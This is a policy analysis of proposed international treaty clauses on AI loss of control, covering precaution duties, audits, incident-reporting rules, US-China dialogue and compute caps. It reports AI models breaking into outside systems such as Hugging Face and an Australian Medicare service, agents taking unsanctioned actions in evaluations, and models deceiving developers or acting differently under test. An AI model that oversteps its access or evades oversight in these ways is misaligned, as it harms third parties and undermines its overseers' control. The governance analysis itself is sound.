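Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must already regulate AI that might threaten humanity, even without a new treaty. They start from the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applies to the environment. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Experts disagree about whether AI poses such a threat at all, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the principle is meant for this kind of uncertainty. They cite an ambassador for Vanuatu, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for proof because they feared the proof would kill them.

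Lawyers dispute how far the precautionary principle extends and whether it obliges anyone to act. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general rule, and some scholars confine it to the environment. But in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges of the Law of the Sea Tribunal held that due diligence requires precaution wherever there are plausible indications of risk, even if the evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues also set out a weaker interpretation, that the principle merely permits states to regulate early. This could help a government defend a ban on risky foreign AI products in a trade dispute, but it would not compel a reluctant government to act.

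The second part of the argument relies on the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee's guidance from 2019 extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as running waste sites and reservoirs. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these activities. Companies have no direct obligations under human rights law, but the state must control them, and its duty can extend to people harmed abroad.

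The precedents are weaker than this summary suggests, because most of them concern dangers that someone had already identified. In the waste-site case, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the tip. The article also cites a case in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger to Australian islanders from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead, but the committee found no violation of the right to life.

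Enforcement would be a problem too. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it has tribunals where people can complain. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has ratified it without accepting individual complaints. Neither is under the jurisdiction of a regional human rights court. The right to life binds both as customary law, but their citizens would have almost no way to bring a claim about AI before an international court.

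Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, who argued in 2022 that there was "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He thought regulators should wait until they knew more, because AI's benefits were certain but its danger was not. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin had earlier warned that precaution based on exaggerated fears would slow innovation. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he favours a large margin of safety, achieved as cheaply as possible.

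That is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it doesn't settle how much benefit to give up. McGinnis's advice to wait for better knowledge is also weaker now, since regulators have actual containment failures to study. The more serious gap is that the article deliberately leaves open what form regulation should take. If its legal argument is right, every state is already bound by something like clause B, but with nothing on the list.

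### Precautions that a treaty could name

Governments come closest to agreeing on testing as a precaution. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress reports that the scheme soon became, in effect, a secret licensing system. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, and draft national standards move toward the same requirement.

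Waiting until release to test whether a model can be controlled is too late, though. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released the models behind the break-ins they disclosed in July 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. A treaty could require tests before a developer's own staff use a model and again before its public release.

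The tests themselves need containment. The system should run where it can't reach the internet or other people's computers, and it should have only the permissions the task requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, across ten runs evaluating what the agents could do. As in the tunnels in Nevada, a second barrier that does not depend on the first would be sensible.

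A means of shutdown is easier to inspect than most precautions. A developer would need to know where every copy of a system is running and to name a person with the authority and technical means to stop them all. An outsider could ask for a drill and time it. The drill would show that the shutdown works, but only on a system that isn't resisting.

Outside audits check whether the developer has taken the other precautions. Shortly before the US-China talks in September 2026, a post by China's state broadcaster asked whether Washington should first subject its own companies to third-party audits. The question was partly a debating point aimed at Anthropic, but it suggests an audit could reassure a rival government as well as a domestic regulator, provided the rival trusted the auditor.

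### What domestic laws require so far

The European Union has the most developed list of precautions. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control, evaluate their models, usually with outside evaluators, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

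Few other governments have gone as far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one, and found that none except the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Nearly all the evaluation bodies they counted have no power to act on their findings.

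California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026). The maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. The law does not require a model to pass any particular test or receive official approval.

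Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). None of the law is in force yet. Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the safety frameworks and audits.

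The audit will be annual. A developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for it, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

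*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes the law but notes that the auditor will compare a company's conduct with the company's own standards. A developer that promised very little could pass easily, while an ambitious one might fail. This is the problem of self-judging states repeated at the company level. If a treaty let each government set its own standard, and each government let its companies set theirs, an auditor could certify full compliance at every level without anyone having decided what was safe enough.

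Audits against a company's own promises are still useful because they can catch a test that the company announced and quietly dropped. Publishing the frameworks also lets outsiders compare them. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. Companies would probably not have fought so hard against the requirement if they had expected it to have little effect.

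### Nobody knows which precautions are enough

A common standard would solve the problem of self-judging only if someone knew what it should require. Engineers usually look for hazards by asking which component might break. Barrett and colleagues argue that this often fails for AI, because a system can learn and adapt, and because the whole can become dangerous even when every part works as intended. They propose examining how people and machines control one another, and where that control could fail. They say it is an open question whether this method would work for AI at or above human level.

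A simpler limitation of testing is that ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a system fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5 percent once n is greater than about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, an evaluator therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. A system that met this standard and performed a billion tasks a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day.

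The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A system that behaved differently when it detected a test could pass three million tests while revealing little about how it would behave in real use. Even Nevada's containment panel, which had a more stable subject and nine years of experience, misjudged the Riola test.

This ignorance is a reason to be modest about any list, but it doesn't make clause B meaningless. Under the 2011 seabed opinion, the standard of due diligence rises with scientific knowledge, so measures that were adequate one year may not be a few years later. A treaty could combine a short list of minimum steps, which inspectors can check, with a duty to adopt better methods as they appear. The parties would argue about that duty, and a government that had done everything on the list would be tempted to stop there.

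### Making developers prove it

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council propose making developers responsible for dealing with the uncertainty. Developers would provide "high-confidence guarantees" that a system will not cross a red line, as the nuclear and aviation industries do for their hazards. Regulators could require these guarantees before deployment, through licensing or certification.

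A duty to take precautions might require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer might argue that a model can't copy itself because it has no access to its own weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer would have to support each step, for example by showing who does have access and how well those restrictions held up under attack. The strongest evidence is a formal proof, which mathematically rules out the forbidden behaviour in every case it covers. Russell and his colleagues call this the gold standard but allow other approaches, and they would add safeguards in case the argument is wrong. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 also accepted rigorous testing or quantitative guarantees as alternatives to proof.

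The proposal depends on choosing lines clear enough that compliance can be proved. It might be possible to prove that a system will not copy itself to another computer, once the parties had defined a copy, but not that nobody will lose control of it, since that depends on how people behave and on everything else the system might encounter. Russell and his colleagues also want the lines to be hard to satisfy, so that a simple filter on a model's output would not be enough. They want companies to design systems to be safe from the start instead of correcting harmful tendencies later.

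International law doesn't currently put the burden of proof on the party that wants to do something risky. Druzin and colleagues favour doing so for AI, but concede that the idea lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. But states can reverse it by treaty. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that it would do no harm. The case for such a rule is that the developer usually holds the information, so a regulator who had to prove danger would first need to find out how the system works. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to find this out and explain it.

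Somebody must still decide whether the proof is good enough. If each government judged its own companies' safety cases, a government worried about falling behind could accept weak ones. But a safety case sets out its assumptions in writing, so a foreign expert allowed to read it could say which step failed. A government would find that harder to dismiss than a general complaint that it had not been careful.

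The burden of proof also determines whether developers can proceed while nobody knows which precautions are enough. They can if regulators have to show that a system is dangerous, but they must wait if they have to show that it is safe. In the second case, a duty to take precautions becomes a ban on deploying any system that nobody can yet show to be safe.

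## Duties to report incidents

When an AI system does something dangerous inside a laboratory, the developer may be the only one who knows. Other developers can then make the same mistake, and regulators can't add the missing precaution to their lists. Clause C requires each party to report incidents to the other parties so that this knowledge spreads while it is still useful.

### What reports add to an outcome ban

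On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had come down too early because they misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a regular way of warning TWA's.

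A duty to report near misses would have applied to the first flight, when there was still time to correct the misunderstanding, while a ban on crashes would have applied only to the second. Like a ban on crashes, Clause A, under which no party shall lose control of its AI, does not cover near misses.

Reports would also help governments estimate the risk. A single company sees too few near misses to estimate how often they precede something worse. A combined count from all developers would be crude, but a minister whose advisers had put the risk at 1 percent could at least compare that estimate with the count.

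Incident reports could also give rival governments some idea of how careful the other side is. The Center for American Progress thinks that China's leaders probably worry less about their own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, they have a strong interest in hearing how American companies catch and correct failures. But they would learn little from the number of reports, because a country that reports ten near misses in a year may be careless, or it may be looking harder than a country that reports none.

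A quick warning can limit the damage from an incident that is still going on. This was the main use of the duty to notify each other that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in their 1971 agreement. Such a warning has to arrive within hours and can be very short, while a report that helps other developers avoid the same mistake can take weeks but needs much more detail. A treaty with a single deadline and a single form for both would probably serve one of these purposes badly.

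### Why "loss of control" is a poor trigger

A reporting duty needs a trigger, an event that obliges someone to report. "Loss of control" is the obvious candidate, but people use the phrase in too many ways. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found definitions based on failed human oversight, on systems that actively undermine their overseers, and on systems that operate outside human control. They also complain that even people who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is.

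Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, ordinary software has long caused people to lose some control. The definition is too broad for a reporting duty, because governments would have to report almost everything. More usefully, Chin and colleagues also point out that control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. An engineer may lose control of a model for an afternoon while the company can still shut down the computers it runs on.

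Translation complicates a duty to report loss of control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many different ways. The usual Chinese term, *shikong*, can also describe a skidding car or a situation that has got out of hand. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence and, in good faith, report different events. Negotiators would do better to list specific events, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to a computer.

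### Incident definitions and deadlines

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have had to specify how soon an incident must be reported and to whom. The *International AI Safety Report* specifies neither, because it defines loss of control for researchers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadlines range from two days for disruption of infrastructure to fifteen days for most other harms. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including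 a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights, within five days.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes these incidents more broadly as including events that involve loss of control. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

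New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The version the legislature first passed would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text closely follows California's definition of an incident, which is narrower than the one in that first version.

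The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary proposes a shared international definition of a reportable incident. It would cover autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control, all to be reported within about 72 hours. The commentary presents 72 hours as normal in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but some deadlines in those fields are much shorter. For example, governments must tell the World Health Organization about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

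### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly disclosed that their unreleased internal models had broken into third parties' systems. One of OpenAI's targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Center for American Progress quoted Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, calling this attack by far the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

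OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), this happened in June during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

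These events are a good test of the definitions, because most people would expect any sensible reporting duty to cover them.

| Definition | Deadline | Would it count the July break-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 wording | None | Probably not, since the companies could stop the models |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 wording | None | Arguable, if pausing training made regaining control expensive |
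| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the breach was serious |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Only if the model deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text | 72 hours | As in California, but not yet in force |
| Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposal | About 72 hours | Yes |

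The EU's AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so a company might argue that it does not cover a model still in the laboratory. In California, a break-in by a model would not count as a loss of control if nobody was injured, even if the model had been outside its developer's control for a week. Reporting duties are therefore least likely to cover near misses, where they should be most useful.

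Under the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, the break-ins were near misses rather than a loss of control, because both companies could still pause training on their new models and so were evidently in charge. Those definitions are sensible for research but poorly suited to a treaty. A treaty that required reports only of loss of control would not have covered the break-ins.

The public can't tell whether either company also filed a report in California unless the company says so, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to, so an American president who had promised to notify China of incidents would need a more reliable source.

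The companies' openness in July is also weaker evidence of good reporting habits than it may appear, because the victim of a break-in may notice it and go public. If a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, no outside victim can reveal it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on something that resembles clause C. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The dialogue was to meet again by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own account, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up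 a new AI safety* (2026) describes as a single page with little detail, also mentions a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026), but he did not say that either government would be obliged to do so.

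Most of the practical details of the channel are missing. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. China's public summary did not list the areas of work that Bessent had described. The governments also use different names for the forum. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

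An AI channel between the United States and China would be of little use if nobody answered, or if the person who answered could not understand the message. Staffing therefore matters, and contacts between the two countries have failed for similar reasons before. At their AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the talks drifted into politics and trade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

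The threshold matters because, without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (EconoTimes summarizes his argument). The Australian case shows how this could happen. If an American company's model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. A prompt alert would help only if they didn't take it for a cover story, so it would need to include details they could check, such as when the model got in and which machines it had used.

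It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. In his speech, Bessent expected it to advance when the presidents met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but by 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed AI. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report on the summit, mentions no session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

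### When a report is a confession

Suppose that a treaty both banned loss of control and required governments to report it. A government that lost control of a system would then have to report its own breach of the treaty. The ban would therefore give it a strong reason to wait a day or two in the hope of quietly regaining control. During that delay, other governments might lose the chance to disconnect their networks or help shut down copies of the system.

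Near misses are easier to report, because a near miss does not breach clause A. But the boundary is vague, and a government could describe an actual loss of control as a near miss. Clause B, on precautions, can discourage reporting because an honest account of what went wrong may reveal that a developer skipped a required test. A government therefore has more to lose by reporting if it has been careless.

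Domestic experience suggests that this fear is reasonable. After OpenAI's disclosure, state attorneys general opened investigations into the Hugging Face break-in, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. These may be proper responses to a company whose software broke into another company's systems, but lawyers at other AI developers will have noticed that they followed a disclosure.

The obvious answer is to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. If c is the charge for an incident that a government reports, q the chance that a hidden incident comes to light, and P the total penalty when it does, the government does better to report only if

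c < qP

In the earlier example, a government chooses between three levels of care, and other states impose a penalty of 30 for each near miss it reports. If one hidden near miss in five comes to light, the penalty for a discovered one must exceed 150, or the government will hide them all. If the other states can impose at most 100, a hidden near miss brings an average penalty of only 20, so they can't impose more than 20 for a reported one without driving the government to hide it. At a penalty of 20, the government chooses medium care instead of high, because high care is worthwhile only when the penalty for each near miss exceeds about 23.

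So a charge low enough to encourage reporting may be too low to encourage care. Raising the chance that hidden near misses are discovered would ease this conflict. If half of them came to light, a penalty of just over 60 for hiding one would give developers a reason to report it and accept the charge of 30. Inspectors and employees could both help uncover them. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and a treaty could require the same protection everywhere.

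### Blame-free reporting in aviation

American aviation regulators took a different approach after the 1974 crash. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The system has received more than two million reports.

A pilot who reports within ten days also gets limited protection. The Federal Aviation Administration may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years, so the system is not quite blame-free. Regulators gave up punishing honest mistakes that hurt nobody because they valued the information more.

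An AI treaty could copy the waiver. A government that promptly reported a near miss would face no penalty for it, even if the report revealed a missed precaution, so long as nobody had skipped it deliberately. The other parties could still require it to fix the problem. This would do more than the allowance for slight breaches of the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, which excused small mistakes without requiring anyone to explain them.

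Aviation's confidentiality would be harder to copy. Anonymous reports work there because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Most of the leading AI developers are in two countries, so an informed reader could probably guess which company, and almost certainly which government, had sent a report. But a neutral body could combine several reports before publishing anything, much as California plans to do in annual anonymized summaries from 2027.

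The example with three levels of care also shows a drawback of the waiver. If a government pays nothing for the near misses it reports, they no longer give it a financial reason to take care. It may still learn from them and improve, but a government that already understood the risk and had decided to accept it would learn nothing that changed its mind. For that government, the waiver would need to depend on correcting the fault.

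### The convention after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded early on 26 April 1986. Other countries found out on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactivity that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet Union made its first public announcement that evening. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines for warning neighbours of radioactive releases, but they were voluntary.

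Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. The United States, Russia and China are parties. The state responsible for an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected if the accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, and then any information that would help others limit the harm.

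The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not prohibit accidents or make the state pay for them. A government that reports one therefore admits to an accident but not to breaking the convention, which it would break only by failing to report. Other states might still claim compensation under general international law, though none brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. The simplest way for an AI treaty to resolve the conflict between punishing and reporting is to follow this model, keeping the duty to report (clause C) and leaving out the prohibition (clause A).

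The duty also covers accidents at facilities run by companies under a state's jurisdiction, so no one has to decide whether a private laboratory's conduct counts as the state's. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments may report if they choose. The countries with the most advanced military AI would probably insist on a similar exception.

The convention's weakness is that the state where an accident happens is the first to decide whether it is serious enough to matter to other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material produced in reactors. French scientists traced the release to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and later research pointed to Russia's Mayak plant, which reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that any of its plants was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger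 anyone, so Russia may have had no duty to report even if the release was its own. But nobody learns much from small releases if governments deny them.

AI lacks an equivalent of Sweden's radiation detectors. Radioactive material drifts across borders and can be traced to its source, so a government that hides a large release risks being found out quickly. A runaway AI system might leave traces in other countries' computers, but investigators could find it hard to tell whose system it was, or whether a person had been directing it. In the inequality above, q would be lower, and a duty to report would depend more on penalties for concealment.

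### What a report tells a rival

A government may also hesitate to report an incident because the report would go to a competitor. A report of a break-in would reveal that the country has an unreleased model capable of it. It might also describe an unrepaired software flaw, or gaps in a laboratory's security that spies could use. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, and a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing a rival's capabilities can lead both sides to take less care.

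Toner argues for telling China anyway, because "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress applied this idea to the September talks, suggesting that American officials open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese side ask questions. It also argues that both countries should publish their research on keeping AI under control, because a country that keeps a better method secret is still exposed to others' accidents and so gains no lasting advantage. The United States might gain even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could build American methods into the models they release to the world.

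This argument is persuasive for methods of control but doesn't apply to everything in an incident report. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a narrower exchange, in which experts from the two governments would share ways of testing models and reducing risks, and possibly commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Chip exports and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda, and neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also thinks cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder it.

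Reports can also come in stages. A first alert might give only the time, the systems affected and what others should do to protect themselves, much as states must report an accident's location but not the reactor's design under the 1986 convention. The technical explanation could follow once engineers had repaired the flaw. This would protect most secrets and still warn others in time.

Short reports work less well as evidence of care. A rival state that reads "the developer has corrected the fault" cannot tell whether this is true. To be believed, a government would have to let outsiders examine at least some incidents in detail, including the developer's records of what the model did and how staff responded. It could limit what they saw by choosing a few older cases involving models the developer had since retired.

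## Limits on development

Clauses B and C let developers build any AI system as long as they take precautions and report what goes wrong. Clause D prohibits parties from building AI systems of a stated kind. It covers deliberate choices by governments and companies, such as how large a model to train, whether the model can change itself and what it can connect to. Officials can enforce it while people are still in control.

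The difficulty is deciding which choices to forbid. Existing proposals would restrict a system's behaviour, its capabilities and design, or the computing power used to train it.

### Lines on behaviour

The expert council that proposed making developers prove their systems safe also listed, in its 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, nine things that AI systems must not do. Two of them, copying themselves autonomously and breaking into other computer systems, bear closely on control. The rest range from helping people make weapons of mass destruction to defaming real people. The council did not recommend that governments adopt every item, and it admitted that some fail its own tests.

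It called for each line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. The line on weapons advice is unclear, because how much the advice helps depends on what the user already knows. The line on defamation is not the same everywhere, because the law differs between countries. The line on break-ins meets these criteria much better, since most countries already treat unauthorized access to a computer as a crime and investigators can often establish that it happened. The unreleased models that got into other organizations' systems in July 2026 would have crossed it.

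These lines set no numerical threshold, so a single copy or break-in violates them. They are still outcome bans, but on a smaller scale, because a company seldom wants its model to break into a stranger's computers either. The smaller scale helps because a penalty can follow a break-in long before anything irreversible happens, which answers most of the timing argument against clause A.

A prohibition on AI behaviour limits development only if it binds the developer before the system acts. For severe harms, the council suggests design requirements, backed by penalties and by automatic shutdown when a monitor detects a violation. How much these requirements constrain developers depends on the proof regulators demand. A developer that had to show its model would never break into a computer might have to hold back any model that was good at finding software flaws.

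### Lines on capability and design

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors in London, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organizer's account, records ideas that gathered notable support but not full consensus. Three of the lines concern loss of control:

- No system should autonomously update its own weights while it is running.
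- No advanced model should have direct access to the hardware that hosts it, or to large financial or cloud computing services.
- No system should use hidden codes to coordinate with other AI systems or with unauthorized people.

The first two lines would forbid decisions that engineers make: setting a system up to learn as it runs, and giving it a password or a budget. An inspector could look for either, much as port officials looked for separate ballast tanks on oil tankers. The line on hidden codes is harder to check, since two models might develop a code that nobody designed.

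The participants acknowledged gaps in the limits. A capable model might get round a block on its access by exploiting a flaw in the computers it runs on, or by persuading a person to act for it. AI systems also already help train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement is likely to look arbitrary. The proposed ban on real-time updating avoids this problem only because it doesn't cover the more common practice of using a model to help engineers write the code and prepare the data for its successor.

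The line on money also needs a number. An AI agent that books flights must be able to pay for them, and the word "large" allows for this but doesn't specify how much is too much. The Future Society also describes capability milestones that would trigger a slowdown or complete stop, but nobody has yet defined them.

### A cap on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence, included numerical limits in its draft agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

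The main limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs while training a model.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
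| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in a declared facility open to inspectors |

Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which adds up to 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore secretly train a model that needed approval, but would find it impractical to train a banned one.

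The cap is low enough to constrain developers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the permitted computing power, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they cap computing power because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities. They present the numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise.

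The draft is unusual in dealing directly with accidents. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, a party may not permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, even if it does not intend to build it. The coalition would also presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would have to prove only how much computing power went into a model, not what the developer intended or what the model could do. The draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is the kind of definition Hernández criticizes. But because of the training limits, nobody has to apply that definition to a particular model.

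Verification starts with the chips. Each state would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared facility and register it, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site for any training run that needed approval. They could examine the code and data, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission.

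Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Below that size, the coalition would depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, which are much less reassuring if a government is hiding the chips itself.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same training caps as the MIRI agreement but a different way of making decisions. A 15-member council would oversee a new agency, and a training run that needed approval could go ahead if the agency had not responded or asked for more time within 30 days. The MIRI agreement's double veto should reassure the United States and China more, though it would also let either block the other's harmless projects.

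### Why the cap also needs limits on research

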